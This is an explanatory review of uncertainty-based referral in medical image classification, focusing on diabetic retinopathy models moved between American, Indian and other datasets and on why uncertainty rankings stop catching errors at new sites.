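# Uncertainty-Based Referral of Medical Images at New Hospitals, Scanners and Populations

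## How uncertainty-based referral works and what changes at a new hospital

Uncertainty-based referral divides the reading of medical images between a computer model and clinicians. For each image, the model produces a diagnosis and a score for how uncertain that diagnosis is. Images with high scores go to a clinician, and the remaining diagnoses stand without human review. Machine-learning researchers also call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes uncertainty estimates for eye photographs, tissue slides, skin images, MRI scans and chest X-rays, and recommends referral to an expert wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

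The models are deep neural networks, which learn to classify images from large numbers of labelled examples. Those examples usually come from a few hospitals, and the trained model then classifies images from other hospitals, with different scanners and patients. Referral protects patients at those hospitals only if the model's mistakes are still mostly among the uncertain cases.

The referral rate is the share of cases the model refers to a clinician, and coverage is the share it retains and classifies without one. A wrong answer on a retained case is a silent error, since nobody looks at the image again. In eye medicine, "referable" disease means disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist, which is separate from whether the model refers the image to a clinician. A model can classify an eye as having referable disease with low uncertainty and retain the case, so no clinician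 reads the image.

### One image through the pipeline

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a common test case. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. They ran the network 100 times on each new photograph, switching off a different random set of its units each time, to get 100 estimates of the probability that the eye was diseased. They classified the eye as diseased if the average estimate was 0.5 or more, and used the standard deviation of the estimates as the measure of uncertainty. The 100 runs together took less than 200 milliseconds.

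For one of their photographs, every pass returned 1.0, so the spread was zero and the diagnosis of "diseased" was certain. A second had an average of 0.36 and a spread of 0.14, and was correctly diagnosed as "healthy". A third had an average of 0.68 and a spread of 0.27, and was wrongly diagnosed as "diseased". A spread threshold of 0.2 would have sent only the third to a clinician.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pipeline with a single threshold, but its experiments differ slightly from clinical use. Researchers have the whole test set, so they can sort it by uncertainty and refer, say, the most uncertain 20%. In a clinic, images arrive one at a time, so staff have to fix a threshold beforehand. The referral rate then depends on the images that come in, and a threshold that refers a fifth of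 patients at one hospital can refer far more at another.

Working systems often have more than one rule for referring images. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests whether a lump in the thyroid needs a needle biopsy. It sends an image to a radiologist if its five networks disagree too much, or if they agree but the probability of cancer is intermediate. On 5,000 images, the system recommended a biopsy for 60%, suggested none for 8.9% and sent 31.1% to a radiologist. The disagreement rule was meant to refer about 20% of images, and intermediate probabilities account for most of the other referrals.

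### Where the sampled predictions come from

An ordinary network has one fixed setting of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and gives one probability per image. Many other settings would fit the training data about equally well, so the Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all possible settings, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates it.

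Monte Carlo dropout takes the least compute. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off random units at each step to stop a network from memorising its examples. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that training this way approximates Bayesian inference if units are also switched off at random when the network is in use. Any network that already contains dropout can therefore supply samples without further training. Band and colleagues used five passes per network and Leibig and colleagues used 100. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so for an image with a spread of 0.27 it is about 0.12 after five passes and 0.03 after 100.

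Variational inference builds the uncertainty in during training. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each one, so that every weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. Training then looks for the member q of that family that maximises

E_q[log p(labels | images, weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

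where the first term rewards a good fit to the training labels and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises distance from a distribution chosen in advance. To read a new image, the program draws several sets of weights from q and runs the network once with each. The method ignores any dependence between weights, which is a strong simplification.

A deep ensemble is several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. Many researchers do not count it as strictly Bayesian because it does not infer a distribution over the weights of one network. Like a Bayesian method, though, it produces several predictions to average and compare. Training several networks takes several times the computation, and the benefit can be modest. Sadib and colleagues' five thyroid networks referred 32.3% of images to a radiologist when used as an ensemble and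 33.3% when used individually, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Turning the samples into a score

Call the sampled probabilities of disease p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and their average p. The usual uncertainty score is the predictive entropy of the average:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.693 with natural logarithms. It splits exactly into two parts:

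H(p) = average of H(p₁), …, H(pₙ) + disagreement

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from the data. It is large when each sampled network spreads its probability across classes. The disagreement between networks, or mutual information, measures epistemic uncertainty. It is large when each network assigns high probability to one class but the networks favor different classes.

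If every sample is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.693, all of it data uncertainty. If half the samples are 0.1 and half are 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.693, but the average entropy is only 0.325 and the other 0.368 is disagreement between samples. If every sample is 0.98, the total falls to 0.098 and the disagreement is zero. If that last prediction is wrong, both parts of the score are still low, so the image is not referred.

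In theory, the epistemic part of uncertainty is the more relevant one at a new hospital. Zou and colleagues define it as uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, and they suggest that uncertainty about an input unlike the training data may be epistemic. But disagreement has often been worse than simpler scores at finding mistakes. Sadib and colleagues made it their main score because it measures what they wanted to measure, yet the plain probability of the favoured class ranked errors better on their own images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) referred a fifth of a set of retinal images using each score in turn. Among the retained cases, 72 diseased eyes were wrongly passed as healthy with predictive entropy and 83 with disagreement. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty because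 either part can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### What referral does to the error rate

Let e be the model's error rate on all cases, r the referral rate and c the share of errors caught, meaning the fraction of the model's mistakes that fall among the referred cases. Out of N cases the model gets eN wrong. Referral removes rN cases and, with them, c × eN of the mistakes. That leaves e(1 − c)N mistakes among (1 − r)N retained cases, so

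retained error = e(1 − c) / (1 − r)

The retained error is lower than e only if c is greater than r. Referring cases at random gives c = r on average, so the retained error stays at e.

A model that gets 10% of 1,000 images wrong and refers 20% to clinicians makes 100 mistakes and 200 referrals. If the referred images contain 60 of the mistakes, 40 remain among the 800 retained images, and the retained error rate is 5%. If they contain 20, the retained error rate is unchanged at 10%. If they contain only 10, it rises to 11.25%, and clinicians are reviewing images that the model was less likely than average to get wrong.

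The same formula applies to the early retinopathy result from Leibig and colleagues, whose model was about 87% accurate on all images and at least 90% accurate on the 80% it retained. With e at 13%, r at 20% and a retained error of 10%, c is roughly 40%. That is twice what random referral would achieve, but more than half of the errors are still among the retained images.

The number of errors caught also cannot exceed the number of cases referred, so c can never exceed r/e. If a model is wrong on 40% of images and refers 20%, at least half of its errors will not be referred, however good the uncertainty score is.

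*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the retained error from e(1 − c), the chance that any patient who enters the system receives a silent error. In the three cases above, this chance is 4%, 8% and 9%. Even in the worst case it is lower than it would be without referral, because clinicians take over some of the images the model gets wrong. In that case, the 11.25% retained error is the relevant figure for a patient whose image was not referred, while the 9% is relevant to a hospital estimating how many of all its patients will receive a silent error. Neither figure counts the clinicians' own mistakes on the referred cases.

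### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Studies of these systems report several measures, and a system that does well on one may do poorly on another. Two of them, accuracy and AUC, measure the diagnoses themselves. Accuracy is the share of diagnoses that are right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

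Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions. An ECE of zero is ideal.

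Referral depends on whether wrong diagnoses get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. At a given referral rate, c measures this ranking of cases. AUC does not, because it compares diseased images with healthy ones, not mistakes with correct answers. AUC and the quality of the ranking can move in opposite directions, as Band and colleagues found when they moved retinopathy models from American to Indian images.

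Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores separate correct predictions from errors, and poor calibration doesn't rule it out. A model that gives 90% confidence on every image and is right on 90% of them has an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for referral because they are all the same. Another model gives 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, which happens on a tenth of images. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.09, but referring the least certain tenth of images would catch every mistake.

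This matters for repairs because the most common one, temperature scaling, changes only calibration. It divides the network's raw output by a constant, which moves all the probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. In a two-class problem, the order of the cases does not change. Mardhani applied temperature scaling to a retinal classifier and nearly halved the ECE, from 0.035 to 0.019, but the model still made the same 17 misses and 27 false alarms. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall from a perfect ranking into five sources of error and shows that this kind of recalibration does not reduce the shortfall. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that contains the same analysis, explains that closing the shortfall requires reordering the scores, which a monotone correction cannot do.

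Ensembles are a slight exception, because recalibrating each network before averaging can reorder some images. The effect may be small in practice. When Sadib and colleagues recalibrated their five thyroid networks this way, ECE fell from 0.029 to 0.014 and the quality of the ranking did not measurably change.

Recalibration changes the scale of the scores, so it can change how many cases cross a fixed threshold. But at a given referral rate, it doesn't change which cases are referred, so c stays the same.

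### What differs at a new hospital

A real shift is a difference between training and use caused by an actual change of site, device, country or patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort these differences by which step changes between the patient's body, the image and the label.

Acquisition shift occurs when the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, the imaging protocol or, for tissue slides, the stain has changed. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on high-resolution research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from 1.5-tesla machines in ordinary clinics. If the research volunteers were mostly older people, there is also a population shift, because brains vary in size and appearance with age.

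Prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is. Sadib and colleagues trained their thyroid networks on a collection in which 71.5% of the images showed cancer and tested them on an outside collection in which 38.4% did. Neither rate is typical of an ordinary clinic.

Labelling practice can also differ. Two centres may use slightly different grading scales, or one may rely on trainees where the other has senior radiologists. This is a particular problem for referral because changing which answer counts as correct doesn't change an image's uncertainty score, so the score doesn't reflect the new mistakes.

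A disease can also take a form that the training images lacked. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic. Band and colleagues studied a milder change by training on eyes with at most moderate retinopathy and testing on severe cases. Referral still worked well. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy rose from 86% with no referral to 99.5% with half the images referred. However, every eye in that test was diseased, and severe disease mostly looks like moderate disease with stronger signs, so the new images differed fairly little from the training images.

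Different types of change call for different remedies. According to Castro and colleagues, a change of population need not cause harm if the training data covered the new patients, and a known change in prevalence can be corrected by reweighting. A change in labelling practice may require relabelling the images. But real moves between hospitals mix these types. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes two sets of skin photographs, one from clinics in the United States and the other from Australia and New Zealand, that differ in equipment, demographics, disease frequency and season. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a new scanner and a new disease rate can change a model's outputs in much the same way. Recalibration can correct for a new disease rate but assumes that nothing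 else has changed, and methods that deal with a new scanner fail when the disease rate has changed instead.

When Sadib and colleagues applied the thyroid system unchanged to the outside collection, AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, accuracy fell from 89% to 67%, and ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The same thresholds sent 63% of images to a radiologist instead of 31%. The two collections differ in source, cancer rate and how the nodules were cropped out of the images, so we can't tell from this study how much each difference contributed to the decline.

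Mardhani reports error counts before and after referral, so e and c can be tracked separately. Mardhani used RETFound, a network pretrained on many retinal images, and added small final layers that estimate uncertainty. One of these layers was trained on APTOS, a public collection of retinal photographs from India, and tested without retraining on DDR, another public collection. Another was trained on DDR itself. The table gives shares calculated from the published counts, with cases chosen for referral by each model's predictive entropy.

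| Training images → test images | Error rate, all cases (e) | Referral rate (r) | Share of errors caught (c) | Retained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS → APTOS | 9.0% | 19.9% | 58% | 4.8% |
| APTOS → DDR | 40.1% | 20.0% | 23% | 38.5% |
| DDR → DDR | 23.2% | 20.0% | 39% | 17.7% |

On its home collection, the APTOS model roughly halved its error rate by referring a fifth of the images. Referral caught 58% of the errors, but that is a loose estimate because there were only 33. On DDR, it caught barely more errors than random referral would have, and 519 of the 616 diseased eyes the model missed were not referred. Much of the retained error came from the rise in e, the error rate before referral. With 753 errors and 375 referrals, even a perfect ranking would have left a retained error of 25%, and the poor ranking raised it to 38%. DDR also seems to be the harder collection, since referral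 caught only 39% of the errors there even for the model trained on it, though the two models have different kinds of final layer.

A hospital that installs such a system can measure r from the first day by counting the images that reach its clinicians. Measuring e and c requires confirmed diagnoses, and Castro and colleagues note that images in clinical use arrive without them. Someone therefore has to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of local patients, including retained cases, because that is where the silent errors occur.

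## Retinopathy models moved from one country to another

Band and colleagues built the RETINA benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, to compare Bayesian methods on a referral task with real images. Every test image has a medical expert's grade, so anyone can calculate the error rate e and the share of errors caught c in each country.

### The design of the RETINA benchmark

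The benchmark uses two public collections of retinal photographs. EyePACS comes from the United States, and Band and colleagues used 35,126 of its images for training, 10,906 for validation and 42,670 for testing. APTOS comes from India and has different patients and cameras. Its images are noisier, with blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina. The researchers tested on 2,929 of them and kept the other 733 for a separate experiment.

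The experts graded each eye from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage). The benchmark labels grades 2 to 4 as sight-threatening, since patients are referred to an eye specialist from grade 2 under international guidelines. About 19% of the American test images and about 41% of the Indian ones have this label.

All the methods use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. The simplest is a plain network with a single set of weights. The others are Monte Carlo dropout and four forms of variational inference. The mean-field form is the usual version described earlier. The radial form draws the weights differently to make training less noisy. The rank-1 form puts distributions only on vectors that rescale each layer's weights, and the function-space form works with distributions over the network's outputs. The researchers also tested each of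 the six methods as an ensemble of three networks, which makes twelve methods in all. The ensemble of plain networks is the usual deep ensemble.

For each method, the researchers tried at least 32 settings and kept the one with the highest AUC on the American validation images. They trained a model with that setting six times from different random starting points and averaged the results. No Indian image influenced these choices, so the test reflects the situation of a developer who does not know where the model will be used. The program ranked cases for referral by predictive entropy.

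### Higher AUC in India, until referral starts

Before any images are referred, the models seem to transfer well. All twelve methods had a higher AUC in India than in the United States, with Monte Carlo dropout scoring 94.0 in India and 91.4 in the United States (out of 100). Britain's National Health Service requires automated retinopathy systems to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and correctly identify at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the Monte Carlo dropout methods met that standard on the American images, while nearly every method met it on the Indian images.

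Accuracy, by contrast, was lower in India for all twelve methods. For Monte Carlo dropout, it fell from 90.9% to 86.8%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AUC depends only on the order of the disease scores, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased".

Referral then had opposite effects in the two countries. In the United States, the AUC of Monte Carlo dropout on retained cases rose from 91.4 to 95.3 with half the images referred, and to 97.4 with 70% referred. In India, it fell from 94.0 to 87.4 and then to 65.3 at the same referral rates, while the plain network's AUC fell to 55.4, close to guessing. With 70% of images referred, ten of the twelve methods had a lower AUC on the cases they kept than on all the images. Band and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty estimates were no better than random referral on the Indian images,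 and warned that a developer who looked only at the AUC without referral would miss the problem.

*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023) reproduced the fall with a ResNet-50 and proposed a way to correct it.

### How many errors referral catches

AUC on retained cases exaggerates the failure, though. In India, the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout on retained cases rose slightly, from 86.8% with no referral to 88.1% at 50% referral and 88.2% at 70%. AUC can be low even when accuracy is high. Suppose a model retains 1,000 images, of which 900 are healthy and 100 diseased. It gives 30 of the diseased images high scores but scores the other 70 near zero, mixed in among all the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 93%, but its AUC is only 65, because AUC gives the small diseased group as much weight as the large healthy one.

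AUC can also fall when the images come from the same country as the training data. In the benchmark's second task, the radial network's AUC on American images similar to its training data fell from 76.9 to 69.0 when half were referred, while its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.5%.

The share of errors caught is easier to interpret. Rearranging the formula for the retained error gives

c = 1 − (retained error) × (1 − r) / e

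For Monte Carlo dropout in India, e is 13.2% and the retained error at 50% referral is 11.9%, so c is 1 − 11.9 × 0.5 / 13.2, or about 55%, compared with 50% for random referral. The table applies the same calculation to the accuracies that Band and colleagues published. The results are approximate because the inputs are rounded averages.

| Method | AUC in India at 0%, 50% and 70% referral | Errors caught at 50% referral: US / India | Errors caught at 70% referral: US / India |
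|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.2, 80.1, 55.4 | 82% / 55% | 91% / 68% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0, 87.4, 65.3 | 86% / 55% | 94% / 73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout ensemble | 94.1, 86.8, 62.3 | 87% / 52% | 94% / 70% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2, 91.2, 67.4 | 86% / 70% | 94% / 76% |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 94.1, 94.9, 92.4 | 86% / 72% | 93% / 84% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4, 93.8, 93.0 | 81% / 75% | 91% / 86% |
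| Mean-field ensemble | 93.2, 94.9, 94.2 | 81% / 76% | 92% / 86% |

Every method in the table caught a smaller share of its errors in India. The radial network, which is not in the table, caught about two-thirds of its errors in both countries at 50% referral, but it was wrong on more than a quarter of the images in each. The conclusion that referral was no better than chance is close to correct for Monte Carlo dropout and its ensemble, too strong for the deep ensemble at 50% referral, and clearly wrong for the methods in the last three rows.

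With Monte Carlo dropout, the model misclassified about 387 of the 2,929 Indian images. Referring half of the images left about 174 errors among the 1,465 retained. Referring another 586 images removed only about 70 more errors. That is 12% of those images, the same as the error rate among the 1,465, so choosing the 586 at random would have removed about as many errors.

The Monte Carlo dropout ensemble had the highest AUC and accuracy in the United States at every referral rate in the published table, and the lowest calibration error, at 0.02. In India, its calibration error was 0.09, and its referrals caught almost exactly as many errors as random referral would have. Its ranking of errors deteriorated the most of any method compared, even though a developer would have chosen it based on the American results.

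The models also tended to be less uncertain about the Indian images than about the American ones. Band and colleagues tested whether they could use predictive entropy to distinguish the two collections. A randomly chosen Indian image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen American one only about 38% of the time with Monte Carlo dropout, and 52% of the time, or about even, with the mean-field ensemble. With a threshold fixed on American images, a model would therefore probably refer a smaller share of the Indian ones, even though it makes more mistakes on them.

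### Mean-field variational inference as an exception

Mean-field variational inference kept most of its ability to rank images by uncertainty in India. Referring 50% of images raised its AUC on the rest from 91.4 to 93.8 and its accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%. At 70% referral, its AUC was 93.0 and its accuracy 92.7%. At 50% referral, the mean-field ensemble reached an accuracy of 93.7% on the retained images, with about 92 errors, roughly half as many as Monte Carlo dropout.

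It was one of the weaker methods on the American images, with an AUC of 83.3 compared with 91.4 for Monte Carlo dropout.

Other work gives little reason to think the advantage is general. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) used images from the United States, Finland, India and France. The best AUC on the Indian images, 96.1, came from a mean-field ensemble trained on American images, without referral. Networks trained on the Finnish images also lost AUC in India as the referral rate rose, except for a baseline network, which improved up to 30% referral. So the fall in AUC does not depend on training with EyePACS, but the exception may depend on how Band and colleagues trained their networks.

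### Severe disease instead of a new country

The benchmark's second task is the severity test described earlier. It has 33,545 American training images with at most moderate retinopathy and 3,524 test cases that are all severe or proliferative, so every test error is a missed diagnosis.

Monte Carlo dropout missed about 479 of these eyes before referral. Referring half the images caught 98% of those misses, leaving about 9 among the retained cases. Referral caught 87% of misses for the plain network, 80% for the deep ensemble and 77% for mean-field variational inference. It caught only 58% for the radial network, though that network's results varied widely between training runs.

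The ranking of the methods for severe disease was almost the reverse of their ranking in India. Monte Carlo dropout was the best method for severe disease but one of the worst in India, where mean-field variational inference was the best despite being below average for severe disease. One successful test on one kind of shift is therefore little help in choosing a method for another.

A method can also detect that new images are unusual without being good at referring its mistakes. The radial ensemble gave higher entropy to a severe case than to a familiar one about 80% of the time, the best result of any method. But it diagnosed only 54% of the severe cases correctly before referral, and 61% of those it kept after referring 70% of them. Monte Carlo dropout usually gave the severe cases lower entropy than the familiar ones, but this did no harm because it diagnosed most of the severe cases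 correctly.

### Class proportions, preprocessing and tuning

The share of diseased eyes is about twice as large in the Indian collection as in the American one, EyePACS, and that alone might change how well referral works. Band and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 samples from the Indian images to match the proportions of grades in EyePACS. AUC without referral, already higher than on the American images, rose further. Referral improved slightly, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on the American images, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

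Differences in grade frequency therefore explain little of the failure. Band and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment or patient demographics are responsible. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two factors from each other, or from differences in how graders in the two countries applied the scale.

The way images are prepared can change the ranking of uncertain cases while barely affecting the diagnoses. Before training, the software subtracts the average colour around each point of the photograph. Band and colleagues widened the blur used for this average from a standard deviation of 10 pixels to 15. Without referral, the deep ensemble's AUC in India was almost unchanged, going from 94.2 to 94.1, but at 70% referral it rose from 67.4 to 82.2. The same change made Monte Carlo dropout slightly worse, so it is not a general remedy.

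The last check used the 733 Indian images that the researchers had kept out of training and reserved for choosing between settings. The program repeated these images until there were as many of them as American validation images, then picked the setting with the highest retained accuracy on the combined set, averaged over all referral rates.

The table gives that average on the Indian test images for some of the methods, first with settings chosen on American images only and then with settings chosen on both American and Indian images.

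| Method | Chosen on American images | Chosen on both |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Radial ensemble | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 92.8% | 90.9% |

Band and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, which is true of eight of the twelve methods, but the other four got slightly worse. The radial ensemble gained the most, but part of that gain came from correcting poor settings, since its accuracy on American images without referral also rose, from 74% to 87%. Monte Carlo dropout gained two points on Indian images and lost almost nothing on American ones, but its 90.8% on Indian images is still well below the 96.6% it reached on American images.

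This kind of tuning is cheaper for a hospital than retraining, but someone still has to grade several hundred local images first. The gain also depends on having several candidate models to choose from, which a buyer of a finished product usually does not have.

### Earlier and later studies with the same two collections

The RETINA benchmark grew out of *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019), and the two projects share three researchers. The earlier team also trained on EyePACS and tested on APTOS, but their networks were much smaller, at about 2.5 million weights. They did nine training runs per method and used 100 passes per image for Monte Carlo dropout.

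Their results look quite different. Without referral, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUC of 74.0 in India and 82.1 at home. Referral helped in both countries. With half the images referred, AUC in India rose to 79.9 and accuracy from 78.6% to 84.1%. Referral caught about 63% of the errors in India and 72% at home. Mean-field variational inference gained less from referral in India than Monte Carlo dropout did, the opposite of the later finding.

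The 2019 results suggested that referral still works after the move to India, with a modest loss. The 2021 networks were much better at diagnosing the Indian images, but their uncertainty was a less reliable guide to their mistakes. The two studies differed in network design, image preparation and number of passes, so we can't tell which change was responsible. The later networks still performed better in absolute terms. With half the images referred, Monte Carlo dropout was right on 88.1% of the retained Indian images in the 2021 study, compared with 84.1% in the 2019 study.

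Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, trained a second network alongside the classifier to score the uncertainty of each image and to weight the training images. They trained it to reduce both classification errors and the spread of Monte Carlo dropout predictions on a separate set of validation images. They compared this method, REVAR, with Monte Carlo dropout and three other referral methods.

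The AUC of all five methods fell in India as they referred more images. With 60% referred, Monte Carlo dropout's AUC fell from 93.6 to 79.8, and REVAR's fell the least, from 92.3 to 89.2. Jain and colleagues call this the opposite of what one would expect, and suggest that the shift partly inverts the ranking, so that classifiers are more accurate on images they are less confident about. Their accuracy figures do not support a full inversion, because with 60% referred, all five methods were 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the retained images than on the whole set.

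Jain and colleagues also report accuracy with 20% of images referred, which is more realistic because few screening programmes could send half their patients' images to a clinician. Those figures imply that Monte Carlo dropout caught about 39% of its errors in the United States and 24% in India, while REVAR caught about 45% and 32%. Random referral would have caught 20%. At 50% referral, Monte Carlo dropout caught about 56% in India, almost the same as in RETINA. Unlike RETINA, Jain and colleagues say they counted only grades 3 and 4 as diseased, although their accuracies are close to RETINA's.

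Pretraining on a large amount of data did not remove the problem. Jain and colleagues also tested Plex, a large pretrained model, on the same move. In the United States its retained accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate, from 89.9% with no referral to 97.2% with 80% referred. In India the accuracy went up and down:

| Referral rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plex, retained accuracy in India | 88.1% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 92.5% |

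Referring 60% of the images to clinicians caught about 57% of Plex's errors, slightly fewer than random referral would have. Raising the referral rate from 20% to 60% to be safer would have tripled the number of images clinicians had to review and increased the error rate on the remaining images.

Jain and colleagues also let REVAR learn from about a tenth of the Indian test images without their grades. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.3% without referral, and from 88.1% to 90.6% with 20% of images referred. The share of errors caught by this referral rose only from about 32% to 36%, so most of the benefit came from better diagnoses.

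### A model pretrained on retinal images

Mardhani's study of RETFound, published in July 2026, used the Indian images as the home collection. The earlier table of its results counted all errors together. The results are worse for missed disease, the more dangerous error in screening.

The model that Mardhani moved between collections has a final layer in the style of SNGP, a method meant to make uncertainty grow as an image gets further from the training data. On 366 APTOS images, it missed 3 diseased eyes and gave 30 false alarms. Referring the 73 most uncertain images (20%) caught all 3 misses and 16 of the false alarms. Referring the same number at random would have caught all 3 misses less than 1% of the time, so the uncertainty ranking was probably useful, but 3 misses are too few to estimate how often the model would fail in a larger group. Mardhani also picked this version of the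 model for its high sensitivity and reports the figures as validation results, so they may be optimistic.

On the DDR collection, without retraining, the same model missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Referring 20% of the images to clinicians caught only 16% of these misses, fewer than the 20% that random referral would have caught, and left the other 519 unreviewed. It caught 57% of the false alarms (78 of 137). Among the diseased eyes that were not referred, the model detected 22%, compared with 27% of all diseased eyes before referral.

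Mardhani also ranked the images by variance instead of entropy, but this did not help much. Referral caught 138 misses and only 4 false alarms, together 19% of all errors. Lowering the cut-off for calling an eye diseased to 0.01 reduced the misses to 10 but produced false alarms for 1,018 of the 1,034 healthy eyes.

A Bayesian final layer trained on DDR itself missed 129 diseased eyes, and referring 20% of the images caught 57 of them (44%). Referral can therefore catch some missed disease on DDR, but it is harder there than on APTOS, where referral caught every diseased eye the home model missed.

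In RETINA, the models diagnosed the Indian images well and only their ranking of errors got worse. Here the diagnoses themselves got much worse, with AUC falling from 0.97 on APTOS to 0.58 on DDR, and the uncertainty scores gave little indication of the drop. RETFound's pretraining was not enough to make the model robust to the new collection in this experiment.

The study has a single author and tests the move in only one direction, from APTOS to one external collection, DDR. Mardhani froze RETFound's weights and trained only the final layers, so retraining the whole network might give a different result. The SNGP-style layer is a simplified version of the full method. It was the only layer Mardhani tested on DDR without retraining, so it is unknown how well the variational Bayesian layers would have performed after the same move.

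## Why the ranking of cases by uncertainty breaks at a new site

Most of the models moved from the United States to India diagnosed Indian eyes well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to which diagnoses were wrong. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) explains how both can happen, using the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Many healthy Indian eyes had scores far on the diseased side.

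### Entropy as distance from the decision boundary

A two-class network gives each image a single score f, called the logit, and converts it into a probability of disease, p = 1 / (1 + e^−f). It classifies the image as diseased if f is positive and healthy if f is negative. Predictive entropy is the same for f and −f and falls as the score moves away from zero, so referring the most uncertain images means referring every image whose score lies between −L and L, for some limit L. The same is true of Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, because they compute predictive entropy from the average probability, which can be converted back into a score.

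Entropy therefore does not indicate whether the boundary is still in the right place. Suppose a new camera adds 4 to the score of every healthy eye. One healthy eye's score rises from −5 to −1. Its diagnosis is still correct, but its entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.58, close to the maximum of 0.69, so it goes to a clinician. Another healthy eye's score rises from −1 to +3. The model now classifies it as diseased with an entropy of only 0.19, so nobody checks the diagnosis.

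With a limit of L = 2, the same camera divides all healthy eyes into four groups:

| Score with the old camera | Score with the new camera | New diagnosis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −6 | Below −2 | Healthy (right) | Retained |
| −6 to −4 | −2 to 0 | Healthy (right) | Referred |
| −4 to −2 | 0 to 2 | Diseased (wrong) | Referred |
| Above −2 | Above 2 | Diseased (wrong) | Retained |

The silent errors in the bottom row are the healthy eyes that were hardest for the model with the old camera. With that camera, most of them would have gone to a clinician.

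A shift of this kind weakens referral but doesn't always make it useless. If the healthy eyes' new scores follow a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 2, the model gets 31% of them wrong. Referring 62% of the healthy eyes then catches 78% of those errors, whereas referring the same share at random would catch only 62%. If the curve is centred on 0, the model gets half of the eyes wrong, and referring 68% of them catches 68% of the errors, the same as chance. If the centre is above 0, referral does worse than chance.

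Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) generalize this argument in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They define the margin of a prediction as its confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Referral removes the predictions with margins closest to zero, so the distribution of margins determines the accuracy at every referral rate. They prove that if this distribution is symmetric and, like a bell curve, meets a certain condition on its shape, accuracy without referral determines whether referral steadily helps or hurts. Real distributions can be lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors, and then accuracy on the retained images can fall as more images are referred, even when the model is right on most images.

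### The long tail of false alarms on Indian eyes

Srivastava and colleagues found such a tail when they repeated the move from American to Indian images and plotted the scores of healthy and diseased eyes separately. The scores of healthy Indian eyes stretched far past the boundary into the diseased side. The model was more confident about some of these false alarms than about any of the healthy eyes it diagnosed correctly.

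Missed disease therefore mostly had high entropy, so referral would catch much of it. But a large share of the false alarms had low entropy, and the model retained them even at high referral rates.

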